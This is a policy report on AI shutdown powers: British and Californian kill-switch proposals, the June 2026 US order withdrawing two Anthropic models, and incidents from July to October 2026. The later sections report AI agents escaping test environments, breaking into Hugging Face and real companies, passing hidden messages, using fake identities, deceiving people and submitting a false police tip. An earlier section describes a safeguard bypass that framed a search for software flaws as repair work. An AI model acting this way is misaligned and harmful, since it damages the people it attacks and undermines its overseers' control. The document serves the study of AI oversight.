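The Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones later proposed a similar power in the House of Lords, calling it a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The government rejected his proposal on September 11. The Cabinet Office said Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue AI*).

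### Both proposals and the copies of one model

The table applies the two proposals to the worked example from the first section.

| What is running | SB 1047's cluster clause | British amendment, if the machines are in Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Training run for the next version | Covered if the developer rents the cluster | The site must prepare for a shutdown, but an unreleased model cannot trigger an order |
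| Copy on the developer's own servers | Not covered, though the developer has its own shutdown duty | Covered |
| Copy on a rented cloud | Covered if the developer rents enough to train a covered model | Covered |
| Copy on a reseller's platform | Covered if the reseller rents that much; otherwise unclear | Covered |
| Copy on a customer's hardware | Not covered | Covered only if the site counts as a data centre and the model serves many people or an essential service |
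| Stolen copy | Not covered, unless the thief rents enough to train a covered model | Doubtful |

The British results depend on the amendment's definition of "used or deployed", which covered an AI system only if someone had made it available to a substantial number of people in the United Kingdom or to providers of essential services. A model still in training would not qualify, even if it escaped and attacked a power company. A stolen model would not qualify either if the thief kept it private. The minister might argue that the stolen copy was the same "AI system" as the version on sale, but would have to rely on that untested argument during an emergency.

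Both proposals therefore dealt poorly with stolen copies of a model, the case where a second point of shutdown would be most useful. Lawmakers could fix this by requiring cloud providers to be able to trace and isolate any customer's machines, while limiting detailed identity checks to customers large enough to train a frontier model.

### Is a second switch worth having?

The strongest reason for a second point of shutdown is that it works without the developer. A cloud provider can stop a model whose developer is unknown, bankrupt, hostile or mistaken about the source of an attack. It can also provide the kind of independent safeguard that older industries rely on. Perez has proposed giving authorities an emergency power over cloud and data-centre infrastructure.

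Sobel said that compliance would cost very little because only "a handful" of data centres would need equipment and some already had it, but he gave no estimate. The amendment's wording was much broader, covering data centres used to train or run AI systems and defining an AI system as almost any software that infers how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Most large data centres probably run such software. The regulations could have narrowed the requirement, but otherwise the cost might have been considerable.

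An actual shutdown would cost far more than the equipment. The amendment let the minister stop a single AI system instead of a whole building, but did not expressly require the least disruptive option. If the operator were only a landlord, it might have no option but to cut the power. The emergency exercises could have shown in advance which services would fail and whether the operator could isolate one tenant.

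A switch that can close a data centre is also a target for attackers. In the same debate, several MPs warned about hidden kill switches in foreign-made equipment. Graeme Downie, a Labour MP, said a manufacturer under Chinese state influence could remotely disable vehicles or industrial machinery. He also recalled that when Russian forces stole tractors in Ukraine, the American manufacturer locked them out remotely. The same kind of mechanism can cause great damage if an enemy gains control of it. However, the British amendment did not require a remote switch, so an operator could have had trained staff verify each order and carry it out by hand, which would be slower but much harder to hijack.

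The government's main objection was that dangerous models may run abroad. It argued that blocking them in Britain would achieve little if the same systems stayed available or were developed elsewhere, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). Monitor's *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, agreed that one country's switch would be largely ineffective without cooperation from AI companies and the operators of the rest of the infrastructure.

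This is a good argument against relying on a national switch, but a weaker one against having one. Agents attacking a British hospital may be running in London, in which case the government would want to be able to stop them quickly. If the danger comes from a foreign model that British organisations use, Narayan's power to make those organisations disconnect it works wherever the servers are. Neither measure can stop an attacker whose machines are abroad, so Britain would then need help from the provider or the country where they are.

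In October the government proposed its own AI amendment to the bill. The amendment was meant to help officials understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that it would give the government powers over AI companies anywhere in the world, including broad discretion to inspect them and test their platforms. Such powers might help officials learn, before an emergency, where a model runs and whom to call, but they would be difficult to enforce against a company with no British business.

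## The US order that took two Anthropic models offline, June 2026

On June 12, 2026, a letter from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to take two models offline worldwide, while British MPs were still debating whether a minister should be able to shut down a dangerous AI system. The department had no kill-switch law to rely on, so it used export controls, which limit what American companies may send or sell abroad. Anthropic carried out the withdrawal itself. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried in News Times, called this the US government's most significant intervention yet in an AI company's operations.

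### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. Both are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, went only to selected organisations that defend computer networks. Fable 5 went to the public with extra classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect dangerous requests and pass them to a weaker model, Opus 4.8.

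A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the release several times and met no objection, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). But an official told Axios that the administration had asked for a delay and Anthropic had declined, an account Uren repeats in *Anthropic Lacks Emotional Intelligence* (2026).

On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies called the administration that night or the next morning. Officials then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to Axios' source at Anthropic, at 1 p.m. Eastern time on Friday the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but providing no details. NDTV's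 *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* reports that a company spokesperson also described the deadline to Politico. Anthropic left the models up.

In the letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any "foreign person" access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The term covers anyone who is not a US citizen or lawful permanent resident, including people in the United States and some of Anthropic's staff. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone, although Lutnick had not specifically ordered a worldwide shutdown. The requirement took effect immediately, and the company explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

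Anthropic's status page announced the suspension at about 8:50 p.m., according to IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison tested access to Fable once a minute that evening, and his *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) records a last successful reply just before 9:58 p.m. and a refusal at 9:59. An official who relied on Anthropic's announcement would have thought the models were off at least an hour too early.

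Access ended nine hours after the 1 p.m. call. Anthropic and the government argued for nearly half of that time, and Anthropic took the remaining 4 hours 38 minutes to comply. A developer should be able to stop its own servers faster than that, but Anthropic did not believe there was an emergency and may not have been hurrying. It also had to involve other companies.

### Copies on other companies' platforms

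Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to Claude through its Bedrock platform. According to Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), AWS announced at 9:26 p.m. Eastern time that Anthropic had asked it to cut off both models for all users in all regions. GitHub suspended Fable 5 throughout its Copilot programming assistant (GitHub, 2026). The hosting company Vercel suspended it for customers of its AI Gateway and told them, "We do not know if or when access to the model will be restored" (Vercel's *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway*).

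Lutnick had written only to Anthropic, which passed the order on, so no official had to find out which companies resold the models or negotiate with each of them. The contracts and contacts that a developer needs to stop a reseller's copy worked, even on a Friday night. But the resellers were willing partners, and Amazon had raised the alarm itself. The episode did not test how anyone would stop a stolen copy or one on a customer's own hardware.

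A shutdown duty would have added little in this case. Anthropic could already stop a model on its own servers and its partners' platforms, and the difficulty was in deciding whether to do so.

### What the order rested on

Lutnick's letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, and it became public only when Bloomberg published it on June 16. It was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to impose a licence requirement on a single company with immediate effect. The department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

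The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a 2018 statute that authorises interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second is an export regulation that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the second ground some factual basis, but finds no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose.

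It was also unclear whether someone who uses a model over the internet has received an export at all. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers three things the controls might cover:

- **The weights.** These are clearly technology, but they never leave the company's servers when a customer uses the model. A control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including researchers needed to fix the problem.
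- **Dangerous outputs.** Instructions for a cyberattack might count as information necessary to develop or use equipment that the rules already control. Banning all foreign access on this ground would make sense only if Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate, which the company disputed.
- **Access to the running model.** This best matches the order's effect, but export controls have not traditionally covered remote use of software.

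Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department concluded that remote access to cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought the department lacked the power to control such access.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter named the models, not their outputs, which weakens the second theory. It predicts the department will argue that access amounts to handing over the technology, since foreign companies could copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers. The essay calls this unconvincing because the same regulations let companies release the machine-readable form of a program to foreign nationals in the United States, even though a determined engineer can sometimes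 reconstruct the original code from it. The department had an arguable case, but Anthropic had to comply at once without knowing whether a court would accept it.

### What Executive Order 14,409 authorises

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14,409 on AI and cybersecurity. Officials complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" it, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). But the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), placed few requirements on developers.

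The order required agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. The deadline was August 1, seven weeks after the withdrawal. Under the framework, developers could give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were powerful enough, using classified tests of their hacking abilities.

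Section 3(c) of the executive order states that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement for new models. Section 5 preserves the powers agencies have under other laws. The executive order therefore neither authorised nor barred Lutnick's letter. Perez adds that the executive order does not name anyone who may order a deployment to stop.

The letter made it harder for developers to refuse to take part in the voluntary framework. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that companies now knew it had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's pathway, according to S&P Global (2026). OpenAI had already limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request, under protest. The Congressional Research Service's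 *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part, but few were likely to decline after June 12. The result resembled the licensing that section 3(c) did not authorise, but with no published conditions for obtaining a licence.

### The disputed evidence

Amazon's researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards by presenting a search for software flaws as routine repair work. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the bypass gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks claimed that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that it acted "reluctantly" after Amodei refused.

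In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), issued that evening, Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor flaws, all already known, and said other public models could find them too. In a later account, Anthropic added that in one case Fable had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, and said every other model it tested could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5.

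Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic asked to review Amazon's report, largely agreed. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that she concluded the behaviour was essential for people defending software and "cannot meaningfully be fixed". About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to rescind the controls. They argued that Mythos-class models were very good at finding flaws but not uniquely so.

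Anthropic nevertheless produced a fix within three weeks. It trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also flags more harmless programming requests. The quick fix supports Sacks on one point, since Anthropic could have offered to start work on it before the letter arrived. Moussouris was right that a fix would make the model less useful to defenders.

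Work at Britain's AI Security Institute gave better evidence for concern than Amazon's report. A researcher there wrote on June 9 that the team had made "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across a wide range of tasks. Within hours the team had obtained harmful answers to single questions, and after two more days it could sometimes get the model to take several harmful steps in a row, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Anthropic could still truthfully say that nobody had found one that was universal. It was unclear whether the British work had influenced the order.

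Kessler told the House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. When asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). But Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic described their view fairly, it is hard to see how their work justified an emergency withdrawal.

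Neither side could appeal to an agreed standard. Anthropic later proposed scoring a bypass by how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could discover it. Amazon's technique would presumably have scored low on the first two measures and, because it was so simple, higher on the last. Anthropic had not yet explained how to combine the scores. Even a rough scale would have given officials and the company something more specific to discuss than whether Anthropic was taking the matter seriously.

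It was also unclear who was in charge of the decision. Amazon's chief executive spoke to the Treasury Secretary, among others, the White House pressed Anthropic to act, and Commerce issued the order. Kessler said that the order, unlike a licence application, did not require a formal review with the State, Defense and Energy departments, and that none took place. A lead responder would have had to compare the risk of attackers using Fable with the harm of taking Mythos away from the organisations defending important networks, but nobody was clearly responsible for doing so.

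### What customers lost

Anthropic's other models stayed available, and users who requested Fable got a message directing them to Opus 4.8. The withdrawal was therefore a downgrade for many people. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called it "unprecedented and deeply jarring" for developers and early adopters.

One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the government on June 23. It had built its platform on Fable and has employees in Canada. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion argued it had a contractual right to use the model and that the department had exceeded its powers. Legion also said that each day without Fable made it less likely to survive, according to Thubron's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*. This claim is surprising because Fable had been on sale for only three days, but a small company can commit itself quickly to a new product.

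The loss of Mythos 5 may have mattered more for security, because it deprived network defenders, including some in allied countries, of their strongest tool. Nadia Kadhim of Aithos, a European research organisation, warned that European hospitals, banks and energy companies could lose services they need without notice or a right of appeal (CX Today's *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity*).

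The order took both models offline before most organisations could have come to depend on either. A similar order would do far more damage if hospitals had been using the model for a year, and the June process did not require anyone to check for such dependence first.

### The staged return

Anthropic's staff began meeting with officials within days. On June 26 Lutnick wrote again, exempting a list of approved organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 he lifted the requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The Japanese company Classmethod found it working on AWS by July 1, as described in *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026).

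| Period | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 | Anthropic's foreign staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 to 12 | The public | Selected network defenders | No special restriction |
| June 12 to 26 | No customers | No customers | Barred from both |
| June 26 to 30 | No customers | Approved US organisations | Allowed to use Mythos 5 only |
| From July 1 | The public | Approved organisations, with talks on wider access | No special restriction |

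Perez points out that the models were restarted in stages, conditional on evidence. But the officials and the company worked out the conditions in private, without public hearings like those after San Bruno. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time" and to reconsider the restrictions if circumstances changed. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to powerful new models, provide staff to work alongside official testers and set aside a share of its computing power for government research. Some of these commitments had little to do with Amazon's bypass.

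Some of the steps that brought the models back could have been taken instead of withdrawing them. The department could have exempted known network defenders and Anthropic's staff from the start. Anthropic could have made Fable's classifiers stricter for a few days and accepted more false alarms while it investigated. Sacks's account suggests that officials first asked for a fix. But the export rules gave them a restriction based on users' nationality, which had little to do with the alleged fault in the safeguards, and Anthropic could not apply it selectively.

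### Justified power or arbitrary power

In the government's defense, a credible company had told officials that the public could reach some of the abilities Anthropic had reserved for trusted defenders. Officials could not quickly tell how serious this was, and waiting might have done harm. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that the White House "absolutely needs" the ability to demand a takedown for a good reason, and that it deserves some deference when it asserts an emergency. He thought Anthropic should have taken Fable down, though he also concluded that there had been no real jailbreak. Uren thought the company should simply have agreed to reassess its safeguards when officials asked.

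This is a reasonable rule for the first few hours, when a mistaken pause does limited harm. It is a much weaker justification for keeping a model offline for more than two weeks, by which time the government should be able to show what it found.

Critics also doubted that the administration would have treated another company the same way. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the new controls. An unnamed source told Axios that Anthropic's choice of Moussouris may have worsened matters because the administration viewed her as a "radical Democrat". An official instead said that no other model had reached the level of Mythos, and that future models that did would also have to go through the administration. The government published neither a threshold nor its evidence, so outsiders could not tell which explanation was right.

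Rozenshtein does not oppose the government having this power, and he finds the legal basis plausible, unlike that of the Pentagon's earlier action. But he describes the letter as "standardless" and calls on Congress to set standards and a defined process. Days earlier, Amodei had proposed a similar arrangement in which the government could block models that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism. At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Kessler replied to calls for clearer rules that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

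Clearer rules could have allowed an equally fast first response by letting an official order a brief suspension on limited evidence. The government would then have had to justify any extension and state what the company must do to restart. Lutnick's letter instead applied "until further notice" and included instructions for applying for a licence. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced the following month, by contrast included a procedure for appeals.

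## Who detected and stopped runaway AI agents, July to October 2026

In July, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for AI developers. Its staff fought them off without knowing whose they were, whereas in June the Commerce Department had known which company to write to. The agents belonged to OpenAI. They had left the environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking skills, reached the internet and searched for material that would help them with the test. By October, several more cases had come to light in which agents acted without permission on real systems or deceived real people. In most of these cases, any response came first from a private firm.

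### Warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI's technical report of August 26 describes three occasions when staff saw signs of trouble before the attack on Hugging Face. On May 26 an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious network activity. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 5, after heavy agent activity had brought down an internal service, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it.

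OpenAI took the service offline that day and revoked the agents' credentials. It rebuilt the service and resumed the tests on July 7. By July 8 the agents had found another way to exchange messages and were back on the internet.

OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any point because it owned the test environment, and on July 5 its staff shut down the affected service within hours. But OpenAI concedes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages, and that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. A law requiring developers to be able to shut down their models would not have corrected the advice of June 27, because the staff who gave it could already stop the test.

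### Two and a half days at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's technical timeline covers about 17,600 actions by the agents between July 9 and July 13. Most of the actions failed, according to Fortune (2026), but on Saturday, July 11, the agents got into the company's production systems, which serve its users. Over the next two and a half days, they gained administrator-level access to several groups of servers and copied four private code repositories. Perez cites an independent review by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, which found that about 700 agents took part in the attack.

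Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday, July 16, dates the discovery to "earlier this week". Staff therefore confirmed the intrusion on Monday at the earliest, about two days after it began. The company's AI-assisted monitoring had connected several suspicious signals. Hugging Face closed the flaws that had let the agents in, removed them from its servers, rebuilt the compromised machines and revoked the passwords and keys they had taken. It also changed its alert system so that a serious warning would reach someone within minutes, any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had delayed its response.

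Hugging Face did all this without knowing which model the agents ran on. It could not tell whether it was a commercial model whose safeguards someone had defeated or an open-weight model that had none. An official with the power to order a shutdown that week would not have known which developer to order. Telling every large developer to suspend its models would have been enormously disruptive, and might have worked only if the order had covered internal tests as well as products.

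Hugging Face first asked leading commercial models to analyse the agents' logs, but safeguards meant to prevent attacks blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days. Few hospitals could have run their own analysis this way. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders greater access to its models' hacking abilities.

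### How OpenAI recognised its own agents

On July 17, the day after Hugging Face announced the attack, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached any OpenAI data. OpenAI had not yet connected the attack with its own tests, although its staff had seen agents take over an internal service less than two weeks earlier.

An alert about OpenAI's own systems eventually led it to the answer. Just after noon UTC on Sunday, July 19, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in the company's research environment, where agents in later tests were extending their access. The agents continued for more than four and a half hours after the alert. Early on July 20, responders removed the accounts the agents had created and cut off their communication channels.

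While tracing the damage, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel them, and learned that it had already cancelled some. OpenAI then realised that both companies were investigating the same incident, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Hugging Face's own investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same account with the outside service.

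Much of the evidence had therefore existed for days, but it was divided between two companies. Hugging Face had the server's name but apparently did not recognise it. OpenAI knew that its agents had a history of getting onto the internet, but not that they had attacked anyone. Someone who had seen both companies' records on July 16 could probably have linked the attack to OpenAI's agents that day.

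Perez writes that OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents "four days later". That was four days after Hugging Face's announcement, but nine days after the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems.

### Shutting the models down

OpenAI stopped the hacking tests soon after it began investigating the July 19 alert, and on July 20 it blocked anyone from restarting them. Stopping the two models involved took longer. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, running with fewer safeguards than the version on sale. The other, which had done most of the damage, was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

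By July 23, staff reported that they had shut down everything running on models in the research model's family and locked away the family's weights. On July 25 OpenAI stopped all training and inference for the research model and its derivatives, which is close to what SB 1047 called a full shutdown. On July 29 staff found and shut down another version from the same family.

A developer may not always be able to stop a model easily, even on its own servers. OpenAI took five days from July 20 to stop one internal research model and its derivatives, and nine to deal with the last related copy, even though only a small number of employees used the model. It may not have been working as fast as it could, since it had already ended the tests and restricted network access. Still, a company with many experimental versions of a model needs an accurate list of them before it can promise to shut them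 all down.

### Who was told and who was in charge

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 and had reported it to law enforcement by then. OpenAI told Hugging Face on July 20 that it was involved, and said so publicly the next day. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had meant no harm.

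Neither company's account describes a public body directing the response. OpenAI worked with its lawyers, the security firm CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and the supplier of the software that its agents had exploited. Hugging Face hired forensic specialists and mentions law enforcement only to say that it reported the incident to them. The companies decided between themselves what to disconnect, what to preserve as evidence and when the danger had passed.

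OpenAI also had to find and warn the other victims. In a July 28 update, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the agents had used exposed passwords or keys to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more accounts during other tests. It was notifying the services' owners directly. OpenAI had good reason to do this well because the whole industry was watching, but the owners depended on the company responsible for the intrusion to tell them how far it had gone.

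### The intrusions Anthropic found by looking

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, the earliest in April, in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left the connection open.

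Anthropic began the review on July 23 and stopped all its hacking tests the same day, before it had confirmed any intrusion. It identified all three incidents on July 24 and notified the organisations on July 27. Neither of the two it reached had noticed anything. In the worst incident, Claude had gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data.

One of the attacks had already ended without Anthropic's help. Claude Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of code, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. PyPI's automatic security checks removed the package after about an hour. As at Hugging Face, the defenders did not need to know who had built the model. Before the removal, however, Claude had taken credentials from a security company whose scanner ran the package, and it later used them.

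In another case, an internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped by itself. This is encouraging, but a safety plan cannot rely on it, because Claude Opus 4.7 also recognised that it was attacking a real company and kept going. Anthropic later edited a record of the Mythos 5 run to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, and found that the model still took offensive actions.

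Anthropic later found a fourth incident. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that all four occurred in tests built by the same outside company and that Anthropic had notified everyone affected.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

The July review covered only hacking tests, so it missed a different kind of mistake that Claude had made five days before the review began. On July 18, Anthropic had its small model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects information on unsolved murders. Claude filled in a form there and submitted a false tip, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

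CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police about the false tip on October 7. Anthropic published its account two days later. The police had been unaware of the tip for 81 days. They then found it marked as spam in the records of their unsolved murder website and confirmed that it had never reached investigators. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

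The tip did little harm, but it shows how hard it may be for a victim to recognise that an AI agent is responsible. The police also receive false tips from people, and nothing had led them to suspect that this one came from a machine. If it had been more convincing, detectives might have spent weeks on it while the company that could have corrected them did not know about the tip.

Anthropic's October report included other cases. In one, Claude submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. In most, the model could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction. Each public agency involved learned of the problem when Anthropic chose to notify it, and Anthropic also briefed the White House. The company called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

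### Cases in Britain and on a German wiki

In August Britain's AI Security Institute, a government laboratory, disclosed that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had deceived people outside its tests. Liu and Gold reported for CNN that the institute was running the models with lowered safeguards. Anthropic's most advanced model used fake identities and tried to plant malicious code. The institute knew whose models it was running, so nobody had to spend days finding the developer. But the case gives reason not to assume that a public body with technical experts will contain agents better than a company does.

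In early September the public learned that OpenAI agents had taken over an old German-language wiki in May and used it to exchange messages, imitating the name of one of the site's administrators. According to *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue,” But Recent Developments Lead Increasingly-Concerned Researchers* (Moody, 2026), OpenAI seems to have known about this for months without disclosing it. OpenAI's July announcement led Anthropic to discover three intrusions within three days. If OpenAI already knew about the wiki, disclosing it earlier might have prompted the same search before the attack on Hugging Face.

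### Detection, attribution and notice compared

The table lists the best-documented cases. Times run from the first unauthorised access to the victim's systems or, in the Philadelphia case, from the false tip.

| | Hugging Face | Anthropic's first three test incidents | Philadelphia tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owned the model | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Who detected the activity | Hugging Face | Anthropic, though PyPI had already caught the malicious package | Anthropic |
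| Who stopped it | Hugging Face on its own systems; OpenAI later stopped the models | PyPI removed the package; one model stopped itself; nobody intervened in the third case | Nobody, though the tip never reached investigators |
| Time to detection | About two days | About three months for the earliest | Up to 81 days |
| Time to attribution | Nine days | The same, because Anthropic was searching its own records | The same, for the same reason |
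| Time to public notice | Five days for the attack, ten for its source | Six days after detection | 83 days |

Victims that noticed a runaway agent first acted quickly but did not know whose model was responsible, while developers that noticed first knew immediately that the model was theirs but could take months to detect the problem. Only the Hugging Face case required two organisations to combine what they knew while agents were still active. They succeeded partly by luck, because other agents had set off an alarm inside OpenAI.

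### When the victim has to act first

From July 11 to July 20, neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face knew that OpenAI's models were involved, so OpenAI's ability to stop its models did not help Hugging Face. A law requiring OpenAI to be able to shut a model down within a minute would hardly have shortened those nine days. An order to withdraw a product, like the one Anthropic received in June, would not have helped either, because the agents were running in internal tests. California's incident reports would also have arrived too late to be useful, because developers have 15 days to file them.

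A victim's own defences protect only its own systems. Hugging Face expelled the agents but could not stop them from trying somewhere else. The research model remained in operation after the intrusion ended on July 13, and six days later agents were breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure. They could just as easily have attacked another company. The developer's shutdown switch is still the only way to stop every agent at once, but it is useful only once the developer has discovered, or been told, that it needs to act.

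Both developers have tried to speed up the second route. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitor that watches for a model trying to escape a test or unexpectedly reaching the internet. It automatically blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This rule would probably have stopped the June 27 test, which staff let continue despite a real alert. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible, but it was made with hindsight and is little guide to how well the monitoring would catch agents that behave in ways it was not designed to recognise. A developer's monitoring also cannot cover a stolen copy of its model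 or one running on a customer's own hardware.

### How reassuring is the private response?

Defenders of private response can cite this incident in their favor. Hugging Face ended the intrusion two and a half days after the agents got in, and found no sign that the agents had tampered with the public models and data its users download. OpenAI identified its own role about a day after the July 19 alert and admitted it publicly the next day. No government agency knew either company's systems well enough to have responded faster, and an official who insisted on approving each step might have slowed the companies down.

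But Hugging Face is an AI company and was unusually well prepared, with its own security team, AI-assisted monitoring and enough computing power to run a large model for the investigation. The two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had noticed nothing, and a typical hospital would probably be more like them. The agents were also trying to do well on a test, not to cause damage. An attacker that wanted to destroy data could have destroyed a great deal in two and a half days.

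Perez's wider study of AI harms suggests that most are not stopped. Two language models classified 1,213 incidents under rules fixed in advance and found no stop in about 80 percent of them. Many of the incidents involved other kinds of harm, such as misinformation, so the figure does not show how often agents escape control. When an agent could have been stopped but was not, the reason was usually a lack of technical means, which is an argument for shutdown duties. At OpenAI in June, however, staff had the means and decided not to use them.

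The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations group of 40 experts, devoted its first brief to the Hugging Face incident. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) concluded that stopping this incident is "no assurance" that people can reliably keep AI agents under control. The panel accepted that the immediate lesson was about neglected cybersecurity, but it was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they are doing. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but refused to treat uncertainty about one as a sign of safety.

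The concealment that the panel discussed could affect who is able to respond to an attack. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from logs that the agents had left on an outside service, and OpenAI recognised it from stolen passwords stored in another. If the agents had hidden their activity better, neither company might have had enough evidence to find the other. The panel also warned that a local failure could spread across organisations and borders, and suggested that countries may have to treat AI safety as a shared security problem rather than leave it to companies alone.

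Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel treated a company's failure to supervise its own tests as a technical mystery. They would put more weight on corporate liability. OpenAI's record strongly supports them. Its staff saw the June 27 warning and let the test run, then restarted testing two days after finding that agents had taken over an internal service. But better supervision might not have been enough. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that OpenAI had rebuilt that service and wiped the agents' messages, yet the agents built a new message board within days of the restart.

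## The federal kill switch bills, July to December 2026

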